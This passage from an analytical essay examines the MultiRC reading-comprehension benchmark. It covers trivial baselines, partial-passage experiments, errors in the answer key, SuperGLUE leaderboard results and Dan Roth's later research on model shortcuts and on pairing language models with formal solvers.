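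The team also ran SemanticILP and the neural model BiDAF, but showed their results only as curves on a graph. The paper concludes that state-of-the-art models "do not exceed a F1-score of 60%", but the table contradicts this, since the regression scores above 60 on both measures. The claim might hold if "state-of-the-art" refers only to systems like BiDAF and SemanticILP, but then those systems did worse than a simple regression, which the conclusion doesn't mention.

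### A program that accepts everything

A coin toss is also too easy to beat. A program that selects every option without reading anything has a recall of 1, and its precision is simply the share of options that are correct. With the dataset's averages, that share is 2.58 / 5.44, or about 0.474, so

F1a = 2 × 0.474 × 1 / (0.474 + 1) ≈ 0.64

That is level with the regression's 63.5% on the test set and about 10 points above the IR solver.

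The measured scores for selecting every option are a little lower, because the share of correct options varies between parts of the dataset. On the development set, Wang, Yu and colleagues list an F1a of 59.9% for this method, almost the same as the IR solver's 60.0%. On the test questions used in *SuperGLUE*, always giving the most frequent label, which has the same effect, scores 61.1%. The regression seems to beat these scores by only about 2 to 4 points. Humans beat them by more than 20, so the gap between people and the early systems is real, but those systems had achieved much less than their F1 scores suggest.

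Selecting every option does much worse on EM, getting only 0.8% of the development questions entirely right, compared with 11.8% for the regression and 56.6% for humans. The low human score suggests that some options are ambiguous or mislabelled, although judging about five options without a mistake is also hard.

### How much of the passage a model needs

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, ran a test similar to the single-sentence test on BERT. They trained it on MultiRC in the normal way, then removed parts of the development questions. The scores below are the percentage of individual answer options that BERT judged correctly.

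| What BERT could see besides the options | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Question and full passage | 78.0 |
| Question and full passage, with the sentences in random order | 75.6 |
| Question and only the sentence or sentences sharing most words with it | 67.9 |
| Question only | 61.7 |
| Nothing | 57.2 |

Sugawara and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 50% and infer that there is some bias in the passages or options. But the score for selecting every option implies that about 57.2% of the development options are incorrect, so a program could get that score by rejecting them all. BERT does no better when it sees only the options. Seeing the question as well adds 4.5 points, some of which could come from general knowledge. Patterns in the options therefore don't seem to explain much of BERT's score, although a model trained on the options alone might find more of them.

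With the full passage, BERT's accuracy is 20.8 points above what it would get by rejecting every answer option. More worryingly, it keeps about half of that lead when it sees only the sentences that share the most words with the question. Shuffling the sentences, which ought to make it harder to tell who "he" is in the stalking example, lowers its accuracy by only 2.4 points. Some of this may be due to questions that failed the single-sentence test but stayed in the released data, and some to individual options that can be judged from one sentence. Scoring the questions that passed separately from those that failed would help distinguish these explanations.

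## What later results show about MultiRC and Roth's argument

In 2019 MultiRC became one of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, and developers of large language models began competing on it. SuperGLUE succeeded GLUE, an earlier collection of language tests that had become too easy. By early July 2019 the best model scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the human score of 87.1. To build SuperGLUE, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues openly called for harder tasks and received about 30 proposals. They tested the suitable ones on BERT and on people, then dropped any that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without special training.

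SuperGLUE included MultiRC for three reasons. Systems judge each answer option separately, the questions require several sentences to answer, and judging pairs of questions and answers suited SuperGLUE's software better than picking out a stretch of the passage.

### Past the human score in about a year

The table tracks scores on SuperGLUE's version of MultiRC. The RoBERTa figures are leaderboard scores from May 2020, listed in *Optimal Subarchitecture Extraction For BERT* by de Wynter and Perry (2020), who also built the small model Bort. The 2022 figures are from the leaderboard of 8 October that year, as given in *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* by Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2022). PaLM and ST-MoE-32B are both Google models.

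| | Year | F1a | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label (accept every option) | 2019 | 61.1 | 0.3 |
| BERT | 2019 | 70.0 | 24.0 |
| Humans | 2018 | 81.8 | 51.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2020 | 84.4 | 52.5 |
| Bort | 2020 | 83.7 | 54.1 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 88.7 | 63.6 |
| ST-MoE-32B | 2022 | 89.6 | 65.8 |

BERT's F1a score of 70.0 is only 8.9 points above what a program gets by accepting every option, while humans score 20.7 points above that level and ST-MoE-32B scores 28.5 points above it. SuperGLUE also had a baseline that averaged word vectors, which scored 0.0 on F1a and 0.4 on EM, presumably because it rejected practically every option. Neither accepting everything nor rejecting everything requires reading the passage, yet the two strategies are 61 points apart on F1a. EM is the more informative score here, and it shows that even the best system of 2022 made at least one mistake on about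 a third of the questions.

Bort, the oddest entry, beat the human baseline on both measures with 56 million parameters, about a sixth as many as RoBERTa-large. On SuperGLUE's Winograd task, where a model must decide whether a pronoun refers to a particular noun, it scored 65.8%. Always giving the most common answer scores 65.1%, and people score 100%. Many MultiRC questions depend on working out who "he" or "she" is, so one would expect a model that reads MultiRC passages better than people do to score higher on the Winograd task.

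This comparison puts Bort at some disadvantage. Winograd sentences are deliberately difficult, the task has only 554 training examples, and de Wynter and Perry suspect that their way of marking the pronoun and noun interfered with the model's predictions. Still, a model could exceed the human score on MultiRC while being close to useless on another test of pronouns.

### What the human score measures

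The human baseline is still the 2018 score of four Mechanical Turk workers. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) argues that baselines like this one are too weak to support claims that models read better than people. It notes that nobody reported what the four workers earned and suggests, without direct evidence, that poor pay might explain the 18.2% human error rate.

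The 18.2% figure is 100 minus the human F1a of 81.8. It is also not really an error rate, because F1a ignores options that people correctly rejected. About 44% of the options in SuperGLUE's test set are correct, judging by the score for accepting every option. If people wrongly accepted about as many options as they wrongly rejected, they misjudged roughly 16% of all options, which is still a lot for short passages.

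The human score on MultiRC also comes from only part of the test set used for models, as Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues note. Declerck and colleagues missed this. They list MultiRC as one of three SuperGLUE tasks where humans answered the whole test set, and give its size as 166 instances. That is the number of passages, which have 1,800 questions in total.

Their best evidence is the answer key itself. They looked through MultiRC by hand and found questions like these:

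- A passage gives the age of the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt at his death as 81. The key marks "At the age of 81" as correct and "81" as incorrect. It also marks "80 years old" as correct and "80" as incorrect.
- A passage explains that the force needed to move something depends on its mass. "Mass of the object" is correct according to the key, but "The object's mass" is not.
- The psychologist Albert Bandura, born on 4 December 1925, won the Grawemeyer Award at 82. The key accepts both 2007 and 2002, though 2002 is only the year of a survey that the passage mentions.

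Even 2007 is doubtful in the Bandura question, because Bandura turned 82 in December of that year and was 82 for most of 2008.

Another question asks which two people the characters in a film plan to murder. The key accepts the full answer, "Miriam and Bruno's father", but also accepts "Bruno's father" and "Guy's wife" separately. Declerck and colleagues consider the partial answers wrong, because each option is supposed to stand on its own. A reasonable person could take either view, which is a problem when the score depends on guessing what the key's writers had in mind. Declerck and colleagues describe such cases as very frequent, but didn't count them. De Wynter and Perry independently complained about typos, ambiguous answers and questions such as "After the Irish kings united, when did was Irish held in Dublin?"

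Random mistakes in the answer key would lower everyone's score, but mistakes that follow a pattern would give an advantage to models, which, unlike people, train on thousands of questions with the same kind of key. In the Gurlitt question, for example, a program that accepted the two longer options and rejected the two shorter ones would match the key perfectly. One example doesn't show that MultiRC has such a pattern, but there is some evidence from GLUE. Declerck and colleagues cite a study that kept only the GLUE examples on which five annotators agreed. On average, the gap between humans and systems changed by more than 3 points in favour of humans, and on some tasks the systems scored lower on these clearer examples than on the full test.

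So the models that passed 81.8 were better than four online workers at reproducing MultiRC's answer key. They may well have been better readers too, but this comparison can't show whether they were. Declerck and colleagues find no real evidence that the models of the time were superhuman, and none that people were still ahead.

### Questions that needed only one sentence

SuperGLUE's second reason for using MultiRC was that answering its questions requires several sentences, but SuperGLUE also included MultiRC questions that had failed the single-sentence test.

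SuperGLUE's version has 7,853 questions, with 5,100 for training, 953 for development and 1,800 for testing. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues label these as counts of answers, but 953 matches the number of questions in MultiRC's development set. Since only 5,825 MultiRC questions passed, at least 2,028 of SuperGLUE's, about a quarter, must have failed. If the failures are spread evenly, closer to 3,200 failed. These totals don't show how many of the failed questions are in the test set.

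Khashabi and colleagues disclosed this in a footnote, where they wrote that they would also release the failed questions as a possibly useful resource. CogComp also counts the multi-sentence questions separately from the total. The distinction was lost when the dataset was added to SuperGLUE.

The University of Pennsylvania's online browser for the training data shows examples of both kinds of question. In one story, Gifford sees a head above a hedge. In the next sentence the man turns, and Gifford is sure he recognises Gervase Henshaw. The question "Who did Gifford recognize when he saw a head above the hedge?" needs only the second of these sentences, while "Who was on the other side of the hedge?" needs both. The browser labels the first question "false" and the second "true". It doesn't explain the labels, but they may well record the result of the single-sentence check. If so, researchers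 could easily score the two groups separately.

MultiRC is no longer much use for ranking the strongest models, but other test makers still reuse its questions. The Gifford question about the head above the hedge appears in Hugging Face's *sata bench raw*, the data for a collection of select-all-that-apply questions called SATA-Bench. One of the options is "Leopard", which a model could reject almost without reading the story.

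### What models could do with part of the text

In 2019, Wang, Yu and colleagues, including Roth, tested OpenAI's first GPT model on MultiRC's development set, varying which sentences of the passage they gave it.

| What GPT could read | F1a | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Five random sentences | 63.1 | 7.2 |
| The whole passage | 66.7 | 11.0 |
| Five sentences chosen by a trained selector | 68.6 | 12.7 |
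| Only the sentences that annotators marked as necessary | 74.0 | 28.6 |

Accepting every option scores 59.9 on F1a here. GPT beat that by 6.8 points with the whole passage and by 3.2 points, nearly half as much, with five random sentences, about a third of a typical passage. Sugawara and colleagues found something similar when they gave BERT only the sentences that shared the most words with the question. On EM, GPT with the whole passage scored slightly below the 2018 regression's 11.8.

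The last row of the table is more favorable to MultiRC. GPT's EM score more than doubled when it was given only the necessary sentences. The marked sentences did contain what a reader needs, and much of GPT's difficulty was finding them among the others.

The selector in the third row learned from examples that an integer linear program had produced. For each training question, the program picked up to five sentences that covered as many important words as possible. A word from the correct answer was worth 1 point, and a word that appeared only in the question was worth 0.1. The selector then had to choose sentences for new questions without access to the answer. GPT did slightly better with the selected sentences than with the whole passage. Wang, Yu and colleagues had therefore found that matching words can help locate evidence, even on a dataset designed so that it wouldn't be enough to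 answer the questions.

Other datasets had similar problems. Sugawara and colleagues tested a strong baseline, BERT, on ten of them, including MultiRC. On average, it kept 89.2% of its original score when only the content words were left, and 78.5% when the words within each sentence were shuffled. These percentages exaggerate the problem on datasets where guessing scores well. On MultiRC, rejecting every answer option without reading anything gives 73% of BERT's original accuracy. An earlier paper, *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018), used simple rules to separate easy questions from hard ones in twelve datasets. The models it tested did much worse on the hard questions, which more often required outside knowledge or information from several sentences.

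HotpotQA, a set of questions meant to require two Wikipedia paragraphs, is probably the closest comparison. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that considers each paragraph separately and so can't combine them. It scored 67 F1, about as well as the best models designed to combine paragraphs. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) estimated that only 18 of the 72 F1 points scored by XLNet, a stronger model, came from connecting facts.

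These results support the first half of Roth's argument, that a high score may not require the ability a test is supposed to measure. They give less support to the second half, the hope that a carefully built test would fix this. MultiRC's builders checked every question, yet models still did fairly well with only pieces of the text. But GPT and BERT both scored far below humans on MultiRC, so these experiments can't explain how RoBERTa and its successors passed the human score. Those models may have learned more shortcuts, become much better at combining sentences, or both.

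### Roth's later tests for shortcuts

Roth continued this work with Geva, Khashabi and others in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), which introduced StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes/no questions. The title question doesn't mention dates, but answering it requires knowing when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. Because the question leaves out these steps, its wording is little help in finding the facts. Humans scored 87% and the best baseline about 66%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

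Two papers from 2024 test language models more directly. *Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, including Roth) starts with questions that a model can already answer confidently. It replaces an important name with a description, then replaces a name in that description with another description, and so on. The model must work back through the chain to find out whom the question is about. Some descriptions contain names that suggest a wrong answer, and models often followed those names instead of the chain.

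*A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, again with Roth) tests language models on classic logic puzzles. In the best known, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers changed details that don't affect the logic, such as names, and tested whether the models' accuracy changed by more than chance would explain. It did for most models, and the researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on recognising familiar wording.

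Like the swapped wrong answers of 2016, these changes can show that a model reasons unreliably, but not that it doesn't reason at all. The results cover models from 2024 and earlier, so they aren't a reliable guide to what models can do now.

### Language models, solvers and a new proof

Roth's recent lectures focus more on what people should trust models to do than on whether models can pass tests. In April 2024, he spoke on *Reasoning Myths about Language Models* at the University of Pennsylvania. In his November 2025 lecture in the University of Edinburgh's *CDT in NLP Distinguished Lecture Series*, he argued that fluent text has blurred the difference between producing language and being able to reason about the world. He recommended using language models for what they do well and leaving decisions to specialised models and solvers. He made the same case at Duke in February 2026, in *On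 Reasoning & Retrieving LLMs*.

This is recognisably the approach of TableILP and SemanticILP, with language models in place of the older language tools. Roth thinks the obstacles to reliable decisions are fundamental and "here to stay". One of his reasons is computational complexity, but this also limits solvers. Integer linear programming is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large problem quickly. The advantage of a solver is that its answer, when it finishes, is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints.

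In November 2026, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to "AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups" (The Quantum Insider, November 2026), a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run, using an unreleased Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson reported in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" (November 2026) that the proof was certified by Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, and that human experts have since read and understood it.

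This is hard to explain if language models only recognise familiar wording. There was no existing proof to match, and a long argument fails if any essential step is wrong.

The use of Lean fits Roth's advice better, since people didn't have to trust the model to get the result right. But his own systems divided the work differently. In TableILP, the solver searched for the chain of facts and decided the answer. Here the AI system did the creative work of searching, and Lean only checked the result.

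Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this arrangement, because a theorem can be stated precisely enough for a program to check. Roth's lectures are about decisions that depend on ordinary language and on information scattered across sources. To check a decision about a contract, for example, someone would first have to translate the contract into formal rules, and a solver can't check whether the translation is right.
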